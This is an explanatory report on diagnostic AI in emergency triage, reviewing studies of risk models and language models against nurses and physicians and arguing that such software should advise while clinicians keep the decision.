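# Diagnostic AI in emergency care: why it should advise and clinicians decide

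## What triage decides and what "advisory" means

Diagnostic AI in emergency care is software that uses symptoms, measurements or medical records to estimate how urgently a patient needs treatment or what is wrong with them. Patients can use it on their phones before deciding whether to go to hospital, and emergency call-takers, triage nurses and physicians can consult it too. Professional bodies in emergency medicine accept using such software for advice but want clinicians to decide on patients' care. The opposing view is that clinicians should not be able to overrule a program that is right more often than they are.

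Much of the argument concerns triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The American College of Emergency Physicians and Emergency Nurses Association (2025) define it as a rapid evaluation that sets the order in which staff see patients, where they see them, or both. US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018. When patients outnumber beds and staff, triage determines which patients have to wait.

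### The first minutes

A triage nurse asks what brought the patient in (the "chief complaint"), looks at the patient's breathing, skin and alertness, measures vital signs such as heart rate and oxygen level, and asks about past illness and medicines. The nurse then assigns a level of urgency. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study from China, puts the time available for all this at three to five minutes. *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), the Emergency Nurses Association's position statement, reserves the task for clinicians with at least a registered nurse's training and a year of emergency department experience.

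Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse works through its four steps in order. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) includes the case of a 57-year-old who has had a cough for several days and had a temperature of 38.3°C the night before. At triage, the patient has a temperature of 38.5°C, a respiratory rate of 26 breaths a minute, a heart rate of 100 and an oxygen saturation of 90%. The handbook gives an answer for this case, and the steps that follow apply its criteria to reach that answer.

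- Step A: does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately, such as help with breathing or an emergency drug? If so, the level is 1. This patient is ill but awake and talking, and the answer is no.
- Step B: is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? Signs of a stroke would qualify for level 2, as would a fever during chemotherapy. A cough and fever that look like pneumonia or a virus do not qualify on appearance alone.
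- Step C: how many kinds of resource will the patient need before staff can decide on admission or discharge? No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Blood tests count as one resource however many the physician orders, and a chest X-ray is another. The patient will probably need both, so the provisional level is 3.
- Step D: are the vital signs outside the limits for the patient's age? For adults the limits are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. The heart rate sits exactly on its limit, but the breathing rate and the oxygen level are both beyond theirs. The nurse raises the patient to level 2.

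Step D calls for the nurse to reconsider the triage level, but she or he may leave it unchanged. In another of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because her other signs are normal. The handbook moves a 72-year-old with chronic lung disease to level 2 because she has an infected cat bite and takes steroids that can mask the body's response to infection. Her oxygen saturation of 91% is usual for her, and a nurse could easily attribute all her readings to her lungs.

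Patients at ESI levels 1 and 2 get priority for immediate evaluation, those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area where they don't need a bed, and those at level 3 typically wait longest. The ESI sets no maximum wait, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales.

### Counting the errors

If the nurse had stopped at step C, the 57-year-old would have joined the queue at level 3. This would have been under-triage, which delays care by giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants. Over-triage gives a patient too high an urgency and uses staff and beds that other patients need. Two rates measure how well a person or tool avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies identified as emergencies, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies identified as non-emergencies.

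*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in California. The study counted patients as critically ill if they later needed an intervention such as ventilation or certain emergency drugs. Nurses using the ESI had placed 65.9% of these patients at level 1 or 2 (the sensitivity) and 83.4% of the others at levels 3 to 5 (the specificity). The table applies those rates to 10,000 visits and assumes that 300 of the patients are critically ill, close to the proportion implied by the study's other figures.

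| Level the nurse assigns | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 198 | 1,610 | 1,808 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 102 | 8,090 | 8,192 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 102 patients in the lower left are missed emergencies. The 1,610 in the upper right are false alarms by this measure, but many of them were not over-triaged. Level 2 is for patients who might deteriorate, and a patient with worrying chest pain belongs there even if their heart turns out to be healthy. Sax and colleagues therefore used a separate test for over-triage, based mainly on how few resources a patient used. They found over-triage in 28.9% of visits and under-triage in 3.3%. An accuracy figure for a nurse or a program means little unless the reader knows what counted as an emergency.

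There is also a trade-off between the two rates. A nurse who sends more borderline patients to level 2 will miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms, and the same is true of software with an adjustable threshold.

### Three kinds of software

Amiot and Potier (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* that older decision-support programs follow rules or scores written by experts. One example is a rule-based symptom checker. The user enters an age, a sex and a few symptoms, and the program asks follow-up questions that depend on the answers. It then compares the result with its medical knowledge base and gives an urgency category, often with a list of possible conditions. Infermedica, a Polish product, is close to this type, although its algorithms are called AI. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency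 Department Management*, describes how it takes one to three main symptoms, adds medical history and sometimes vital signs, consults a curated knowledge base, and returns a risk score with a colour (red for immediate, yellow for urgent, green for non-urgent).

A risk model learns from past patients' records which combinations of facts preceded a bad outcome, rather than following written rules about symptoms. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied one called TriageGO. Its inputs are age, sex, manner of arrival, five vital signs, the chief complaint and current medical problems. From these it computes three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. High values of the first two lead to a recommendation of level 1 or 2, and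 the probability of admission sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short written explanation of the factors behind it.

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and generate text. The input can be a patient's own description, a nurse's notes or a whole medical record, and the output can be an urgency level, a list of diagnoses or a paragraph of advice. The model produces this output using patterns it learned from very large amounts of training data. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models for an ESI level, giving them either the finished record or a conversation between nurse and patient that was revealed a portion at a time.

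The models' instructions set out the four ESI steps with a small difference at step D, where any vital sign beyond its limit moved the patient up to level 2. The 34-year-old with a heart rate of 102 would therefore go to level 2, while the handbook keeps her at level 3. Turning a nurse's guideline into instructions for a machine can remove a judgment that the guideline left to the nurse.

### Four points of use

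Where people use a program determines what information it has and who can correct it. On the patient's phone, a symptom checker or an LLM has only what the person types, usually without vital signs, and no clinician is present. During an emergency call, the call-taker listens to the patient, or sometimes a bystander, and has to decide whether to send an ambulance and how quickly. Software can work from the call-taker's notes or a transcript, but nobody handling the call can see the patient.

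The triage desk is a natural place for a risk model because the nurse already takes the measurements the model needs and can compare its output with the patient. A physician asks for a second opinion later, when the record may also hold examination findings, blood results and scans, and more often asks about the diagnosis than about the patient's place in the queue.

### From advice to decision

In this report, an advisory tool is software whose output changes a patient's care only after a clinician has decided to act on it. A definitive tool determines the patient's urgency, diagnosis or destination without a clinician's decision. A phone app that advises someone to stay at home is therefore not advisory, even though the user may ignore it, because no clinician has decided whether to act on its advice.

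Inside a hospital there are degrees between the two. Suppose that a program has wrongly rated the 57-year-old with the cough at level 3.

At the mildest degree, the program only shows information. It might highlight the oxygen reading, but it shows no rating of its own, and the nurse chooses the level. Sax and colleagues suggest a flag of this sort for patients who take insulin or have recently been in intensive care, since nurses under-triage them more often. At the next degree, the program recommends a level. The screen shows "level 3" and the nurse enters whatever level seems right, which is how TriageGO works. A default goes further, because the program fills in level 3 and that level stands unless the nurse changes it. Finally, the program can act alone, assigning the level and placing the patient in the queue without anyone checking.

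Only the last of these is openly definitive. But a default that nobody examines has the same effect, because the output changes the patient's care without a clinician deciding that it should.

A plain recommendation can have the same effect. To disagree with "level 3", the nurse must assess the patient independently, which takes most of the few minutes available. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* (2024) describes emergency clinicians as making rapid decisions on limited information, often under cognitive overload. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias. A nurse who has not yet measured the patient's oxygen level has no reason to object to level 3. A physician who later sees only the number cannot tell whether a person or a program chose it.

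The Emergency Nurses Association warns that colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to lower a patient's level because the department is full. A program that had already proposed the lower level would make that pressure harder to resist. The Association also advises against changing a level once the nurse has assigned it, unless the patient's condition changes, so a mistaken suggestion that the nurse accepts will probably stand until a physician sees the patient.

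Sometimes the hospital's instructions narrow the choice. Boğa compared Infermedica with two conventional scales among 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital. The study describes Infermedica as a decision-support tool, but its protocol required nurses to use the system they were assigned. That rule makes sense in a trial, which has to keep its groups distinct, but in ordinary practice it would leave "advisory" with little meaning.

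Recommendations can shift many patients between triage levels. Levin and colleagues report that after three US emergency departments introduced TriageGO, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Nurses could override the recommendations throughout. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and some of the researchers work for the diagnostics company Danaher. It is also unclear from the figures whether nurses considered the recommendations and agreed, or simply followed them.

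### The thesis and the main objection

In its strongest form, the thesis is that a program's output should never by itself settle how urgent a patient is, what the patient has or where the patient goes, however well the program performs on average. A clinician who has assessed the patient should decide, with enough time and information to reach a different answer and the authority to act on it. The clinician can notice things that nobody has entered in the record, recognise a case unlike those the program learned from, and answer to the patient for the outcome. The All Emergency Medicine AI Summit's *Statement of Principles* (2026) takes this position for physicians, who are to "retain authority for patient care decisions". Proehl takes the same position on triage, arguing that validated programs may support the process but cannot replace a competent clinician's judgment and involvement in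 real time.

The main objection is that such a rule could lead to more deaths. If an imperfect program still recognises emergencies more reliably than the clinicians who use it, and they cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong, then each override (a decision to act against the recommendation) will on average replace a better judgment with a worse one. Reviewing the program's output also takes clinicians' time away from other patients. Proehl's own statement cites some of the evidence for this objection. In one study, a machine-learning program assigned triage levels significantly more accurately than nurses did, and a review found that such models predicted death, critical care and admission to hospital better than conventional triage scales.

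## How accurate the software is compared with emergency clinicians

The first argument for giving software more authority is that triage often goes wrong without it. Nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of the Californian visits that Sax and colleagues analysed, and about nine in ten of those errors were over-triage. The nurses also missed a third of critically ill patients, including people with septic shock assigned to level 3 who went on to need a breathing tube, and stroke patients assigned to level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

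Most of the errors were less serious. A patient at level 4 who needed two kinds of test also counted as under-triaged. When Sax and colleagues applied a stricter definition, aimed mainly at patients at levels 3 and 4 who needed a critical intervention, under-triage fell from 3.3% of visits to 1.1%. About a quarter of the over-triage was similarly clear-cut, involving patients at level 2 or 3 who went home without needing any resources. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjusting for other factors. This variation is part of the argument for software, because a risk model applies the same formula at every hospital and on every shift.

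No nurse or program could bring these rates to zero. Sax and colleagues judged each triage level by the treatment the patient later received, which the nurse could not have known, and some patients deteriorated after triage. The nurses were also using version 4 of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023. In a fair comparison, researchers would give the program only the information available at triage and judge it and the nurse by the same outcome.

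### Risk models against triage scales

A meta-analysis by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pools four comparisons of this kind from 2018 to 2021. In each study, a risk model predicted which adult emergency patients would need critical care or deteriorate.

The pooled measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who went on to need critical care than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pooled AUC was 0.874, so the models gave the higher score to the patient who needed critical care in about 87 of every 100 such pairs.

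All four studies also reported an AUC for conventional triage. The models scored 0.894 against 0.797, 0.860 against 0.740, 0.876 against 0.768, and 0.861 against 0.796. On average, the models ordered about 87 in 100 pairs of patients correctly, compared with about 78 for conventional triage. Part of the lead may come from finer grading, because a model can give different scores to patients who share a level on a five-level scale. In the Californian study, three in five patients were at level 3. Finer grading is still a real advantage to a department with a long queue at that level.

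Ashour and colleagues did not calculate a pooled estimate of the software's lead over conventional triage because the studies lacked the necessary statistics. Results differed considerably between studies, and the team would expect a model's AUC in a new setting to fall between 0.803 and 0.922. They judged only one of the 14 prediction-model studies in their wider review to have a low risk of bias.

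### From a ranking to a threshold

Two models with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold a department uses to classify patients as urgent, because AUC summarizes how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds.

Suppose that 10 of 100 patients are emergencies. Model A ranks nine of them at the top and the tenth last. Model B ranks nine non-emergencies first, then all ten emergencies, then everyone else. There are 900 possible pairs of one emergency and one non-emergency, and each model orders 810 of them correctly, so each has an AUC of 0.90. If staff treat the top 19 patients as urgent, they catch every emergency with model B but miss one with model A. If they can treat only the top nine as urgent, they catch nine emergencies with model A and none with model B.

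The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If all of a program's risk estimates were halved, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same. But a hospital that treats anyone above a 10% risk as urgent would then miss a patient whose true risk is 16%, because the program would show 8%. Errors like this can occur when a hospital adopts a model developed on different patients.

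Some studies did report sensitivity and specificity at a particular threshold, and Ashour and colleagues used these to model the effect on 10,000 emergency visits. In their model, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses than conventional triage and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. When a study did not give the rate of critical illness, they assumed one, typically 5% to 10%. At those rates, the reduction in misses is a gain in sensitivity of 1 to 8 percentage points. The rate in the Californian hospitals was closer to 3%, which would leave fewer misses to prevent. Ashour and colleagues call the figures illustrative, and no hospital has observed them.

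### A language model against two physicians

The best-known evidence for LLMs concerns diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1, a model from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston teaching hospital. They published the results in *Science* in April as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. An earlier version of the paper (2024), titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* before "superhuman" was dropped, gives more detail on the method.

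The researchers randomly selected cases from patients the hospital had admitted to general medicine or intensive care over two weeks. They took the text in each record at three points: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission. The triage text included the nurse's note, vital signs and basic facts such as age and chief complaint. Examination findings, blood results and imaging reports came later. At each point, two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors), o1 and an older model, GPT-4o, read the same text and each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

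Two other attending physicians had already read each complete record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. To hide the source, the researchers had another LLM spell out abbreviations and put all the lists in the same format. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or a machine, one scorer answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

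The table gives the share of the 76 patients for whom a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it (a score of 4 or 5), with the number of patients in brackets.

| Decision point | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

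Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 was only two patients ahead of physician 1. The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, from The Public's Radio, describes a patient whose illness the model correctly linked to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

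These were real records, with the gaps and clutter that written test cases leave out, and the physicians had exactly the same information as the model. That makes the study stronger evidence than most. It is still some distance from a test of emergency care:

- Both comparison physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they were reading about patients they had never met.
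- The text at triage included the nurse's own urgency level and presumptive diagnosis. The model was therefore adding to a triage assessment that a nurse had already made.
- Every patient was ill enough for admission. The results cannot show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone who could safely go home.
- Nobody asked the model how urgently the patient needed care.
- The two scorers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, which is moderate agreement once chance is taken into account.

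The software and the clinicians also worked only from text. Clinicians at the bedside can hear distress in a patient's voice and see how the patient looks. Brodeur and colleagues note that existing models reason less well about sounds and images.

The paper's other experiments used written cases and mostly tested o1-preview, an early release of the model. On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians scored 34% with conventional reference sources and 41% with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. These results may be the best evidence against a clinician's veto, because physicians who could consult GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone, which makes it hard to see what their review adds. However, five cases are very few, and a physician reading a written case cannot observe anything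 about the patient that the text leaves out.

Another experiment came closer to the purpose of triage. For 18 teaching cases, the researchers measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must consider, appeared in the answers at the triage stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly better than for physicians or GPT-4.

OpenAI has since replaced o1 with several generations of newer models. Brodeur and colleagues reasonably expect these to do as well or better, so the table may understate what software can now do. The study also did not test the current models that a hospital might buy.

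### Language models on real triage records

A model can be good at naming diseases and still be poor at assigning urgency. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the triage notes of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, where physicians do the triage. They compared the models' ESI levels with the physicians' using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes larger disagreements more heavily.

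DeepSeek agreed most closely with the physicians, with a kappa of 0.467, and chose the same urgency level for 59.4% of patients. Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 0.258 in its slower "thinking" mode and 0.176 in its instant mode. All seven models tended to choose more urgent levels than the physicians did. But GPT-5's instant mode, when asked to predict admission, identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians had admitted.

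The models scored poorly against an answer key made up of the physicians' own triage levels, so a model lost marks if it chose the correct level for a patient the physician had under-triaged. This design can show that software and clinicians disagree, but not which of them is right, and the Californian figures give little reason to assume that the clinician always is. Nedos and colleagues also gave every model the same general instruction, without adapting it to any of them. Some notes lacked vital signs, mainly those of patients who were clearly not very ill.

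How well an LLM triages depends heavily on its prompt. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. Agreement between the models' triage levels and the nurses' ranged from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through triage step by step reached the top of that range, which is close to the agreement other studies report between two human raters. The choice of prompt appeared to matter more than the size or design of the model. Most models were also overconfident. When the researchers repeated the task, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases, so LLMs don't necessarily share the consistency that makes risk models attractive.

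One small study avoids the problem with the answer key by checking triage levels against what happened to patients afterwards. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) gave an LLM, DeepSeek-V3, access to Hong Kong's triage guidelines and to 3,000 past cases from the same hospital. For each new patient, the system looked up relevant guideline sections and similar cases before choosing a level, which took about a minute. Of the 226 patients checked, 130 had a high-risk course. The system had given a suitably urgent level to 124 of them (95.4%) and the triage nurses to 117 (90.0%), a statistically significant difference. The system raised no more false alarms than the nurses.

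Making the case for software takes results like this one, where patients' outcomes decided who was right. But the result amounts to seven patients at a single hospital, in a secondary analysis of old records. The sample also contained more patients at the rarest urgency levels than an emergency department would see on an ordinary day. Access to guidelines and past cases also affected accuracy. Measured against the judgment of senior nurses, the same LLM over-triaged 28.8% of patients without that access and 12.7% with it.

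Some tests of newer models still rely on invented patients. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models on 50 written vignettes. Srirag and colleagues found that LLMs hold on to the chief complaint as new information arrives, so a finished record is easier for them to work from than a patient who is still talking.

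### A second opinion or an unsupervised decision

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1 as a source of second opinions, and their results support that use better than letting it decide. At triage, physician 1's list missed the diagnosis in 34 patients, and the model's list missed it in 25. The totals do not show how many patients both lists missed, but the model must have found the diagnosis in at least nine patients whom the physician missed. A second opinion would have given the physician the right diagnosis in all of those cases, though the physician would still have had to pick it out from as many as four wrong ones.

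The model's list omitted the correct diagnosis for 25 patients, compared with 34 for physician 1 working alone, so replacing the physician with the model would have produced a net gain of nine patients. The gross gains and losses could both be much larger, because the model may have found diagnoses that the physician missed and missed others that the physician found. With the physician replaced, there would have been no second list to consult for the 25 patients. The model's better result on diagnosis from text would justify replacing a physician who only read records and named diseases, but in an emergency department someone also has to choose tests, start treatment and decide where the patient goes. Peter Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might name the right disease and still "suggest unnecessary testing that could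 expose a patient to harm".

The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and see an "urgent need for prospective trials to evaluate these technologies in real-world patient care". A prospective trial would put the program into use and then track what happened to patients, including delays, unnecessary tests and deaths. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, says the model is more "like a second set of eyes". He thinks its most obvious use is to spot when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction. He does not believe it could replace doctors, because they gather much of the information it depends on.

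Trials matter as much for risk models. A review of 14 studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found AUCs above 0.90 in several of them. It found no prospective or randomised trials, and no evidence yet that the models had reduced deaths or improved patient flow. The reviewers attributed these gaps to the field's early stage of testing and did not conclude that the models had failed.

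## Why a missed emergency counts for more than a false alarm

A missed emergency can do more harm than a false alarm, so error rates alone cannot show how cautious a triage nurse or a program should be. A patient who goes to the emergency department with a strained muscle loses an evening and occupies a bed, while one who stays at home with a heart attack may die. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, emergency clinicians miss 2% to 4% of patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related conditions), and the missed patients die at nearly twice the rate of those admitted to hospital.

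### How likely an emergency has to be

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, C_over the cost of a false alarm and C_under the cost of a miss. If staff treat the patient as an emergency, they will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. If they do not, the expected cost is p × C_under. Emergency treatment is the better choice when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over,

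which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

The probability of an emergency at which staff should act depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so staff should act when an emergency is more likely than not. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 11, a case that Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also work through in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

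In medicine, this method is called the threshold model, from Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy patient loses by it. This is the same formula, with B as the harm from a miss and H as the harm from a false alarm. At triage, the "treatment" is emergency assessment. The formula applies when the doctor has to decide without further tests. For cases where a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets one threshold for testing and a second for treating without the test.

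A typical caller with chest pain might have a 5% chance of a heart attack and more probably have a strained muscle. In *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026) followed 280 people who had phoned a Dutch out-of-hours service about chest pain, and 13 (4.6%) had acute coronary syndrome. Among those with no serious condition, muscle and bone problems were the most common cause.

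Suppose that 100 callers each have a 5% chance of a heart attack, and that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. If they all go for emergency assessment, about 95 will be false alarms, for a total of 95 units of harm. If they all stay at home, about five will have a heart attack there, for a total of 250 units. Each caller should go, even though a heart attack is unlikely.

This conclusion holds only if the ratio is above 19 to 1, where the threshold is exactly 5%. Doctors differ on whether it is. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) asked 313 Dutch general practitioners how many unnecessary referrals they would accept for each case of acute coronary syndrome. Three-quarters set the limit at 50 or fewer, and the most common answer was 10 to 25. If 10 to 25 is used as the ratio, the threshold falls between about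 4% and 9%, so some of these doctors would refer the caller and others would not. The conversion is rough because the question was about all referrals together, not the least risky patient worth referring.

The best triage method for a service can also depend on the ratio. The Dutch telephone protocol rated 231 of Manten and colleagues' 280 callers as urgent and caught all 13 cases of acute coronary syndrome. A five-item checklist, the Marburg Heart Score, would have flagged 208 callers and missed two of the 13 cases. Avoiding 21 false alarms in exchange for two misses is worthwhile only if a miss counts for less than about ten false alarms. With so few cases, another sample could easily give a different figure.

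### Why the likeliest diagnosis is the wrong target

A program that always answered "not a heart attack" would be right about 95% of such callers but would miss every heart attack. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, oppose autonomous triage by LLMs for a related reason. They argue that safe triage means acting on dangerous possibilities that nobody has ruled out, which is a different task from naming the most probable disease.

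In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that it was the worst of her life, or that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), but the tool does not ask about them. It lists tension headache and migraine, mentions a haemorrhage only when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up. A clinician with so little information would ask more questions, consider more diagnoses and be quicker to order a scan.

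The example is invented, but Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations that suggests the same problem. As the patient history was reduced from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases that a model identified as not yet possible to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not grow.

They blame the way developers train LLMs, first to continue text in the most probable way and then to produce answers that people like. In their view, neither stage teaches a model that some errors are far worse than others. Yamin and colleagues' experiments suggest that this claim is too strong. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek 1,248 versions of written triage cases, and asked separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. From the two answers, they worked out the relative weighting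 of misses and false alarms that best explained each model's choices. For example, a model that refers patients whenever its own estimate exceeds 1 in 11 behaves as though a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

When the instructions gave no ratio for weighing misses against false alarms, the models still gave moderate to strong weight to avoiding misses, though the amount varied widely between models. When the instructions stated a ratio, the more capable models shifted their recommendations in the right direction. The Claude models shifted less than the instructions called for, and GPT-5-mini barely shifted unless its reasoning mode was on.

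Weaker models do much worse. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried three wordings of the same cost instruction on four older models that anyone can download. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly to rising costs for both kinds of error, and both of those models failed when the researchers paraphrased the instruction.

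A hospital using a capable model can therefore choose how heavily to weigh misses, but it would have to check that the model complies. Yamin and colleagues found most of the models' stated probabilities poorly calibrated, so the hospital could not simply apply a 2% cut-off to them. Yamin and colleagues suggest finding the right cut-off from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. None of this deals with the woman and her suitcase, because the study gave each model a finished case and did not test whether it would have asked the question that mattered.

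### Errors that an average hides

An accuracy figure counts every error equally, so it can rank a more dangerous program above a safer one. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) shows how this can happen, using 200 synthetic cases of feverish illness built from the statistics of 1,200 real visits to primary health centres. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, which runs a clinical AI platform in Nigeria. For each case, a model had to choose whether to treat the patient at the centre, refer them to hospital that day, or refer them immediately. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

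| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| "Refer now" patients moved to "refer today" (of 100) | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| "Refer today" patients kept at the centre (of 60) | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| "Refer today" patients sent immediately (of 60) | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| "Treat here" patients referred (of 40) | 19 | 9 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate, but it recommended keeping 21 patients at the centre who needed hospital that day, five times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's errors were mainly recommendations to send patients to hospital too soon.

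More seriously, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies from "refer now" to "refer today", a delay that Gabriel and Olawuyi consider likely to be fatal in bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis. An earlier version of their benchmark would have given this model a perfect safety score, because it counted an emergency as missed only if the model kept the patient at the centre instead of referring them.

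Gabriel and Olawuyi also propose costs for each error in a typical Nigerian setting. Moving an emergency down one level costs 8, sending a "refer today" patient immediately costs 2, and sending a "treat here" patient immediately costs 3. On that scale, the 77 downgrades cost 616. Referring all 200 patients immediately, without reading a single case, would cost 240. The other two models come in below that, at no more than 179 for Claude and 200 for Llama 3.3 70B. (These totals come from the counts in the table, because the average costs printed in the paper do not follow from its own list of costs.)

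Measuring severe errors separately helps, but how much it helps depends largely on how "severe" is defined. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave models 300 messages patients had posted to an online medical service. The four possible answers were self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Zhou and Li counted under-triage as severe only when the answer was at least two levels too low.

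The four leading LLMs had no severe under-triage, while two older kinds of text classifier had rates of 27% and 31%. This is an advantage, since sending an emergency to self-care is worse than sending it to a clinician the next day. But an error does not count as severe if the emergency is placed one level too low, where it can wait up to 48 hours for review. Llama 3.1 8B placed 15 of the 26 emergencies at that level and recognised the other 11. Zero severe errors among 26 emergencies is also compatible with a true rate of about 11%, and Zhou and Li warn that the result does not guarantee safety. No clinician had confirmed the answers that were treated as correct.

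Claude Haiku 4.5 was their most accurate model by the main score, but GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of under-triage, at 5.3%. INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) describes a prototype that chose the exact ESI level in only 56 of 100 handbook cases but under-triaged just two, so nearly all its errors were over-triage. *AcuityBench* (2026) found the same trade-off between two larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged least but over-triaged often, and GPT-5-mini did the reverse.

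An average can also look good because it leaves out some patients. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where the system's confidence passed a set level. In the remaining encounters, agreement was 87.0%.

### The same threshold for clinicians

The derivation applies whether a nurse or a program estimates the probability. Leaving a patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack in the queue is the same mistake in either case, and the nurses in the Californian study missed a third of critically ill patients.

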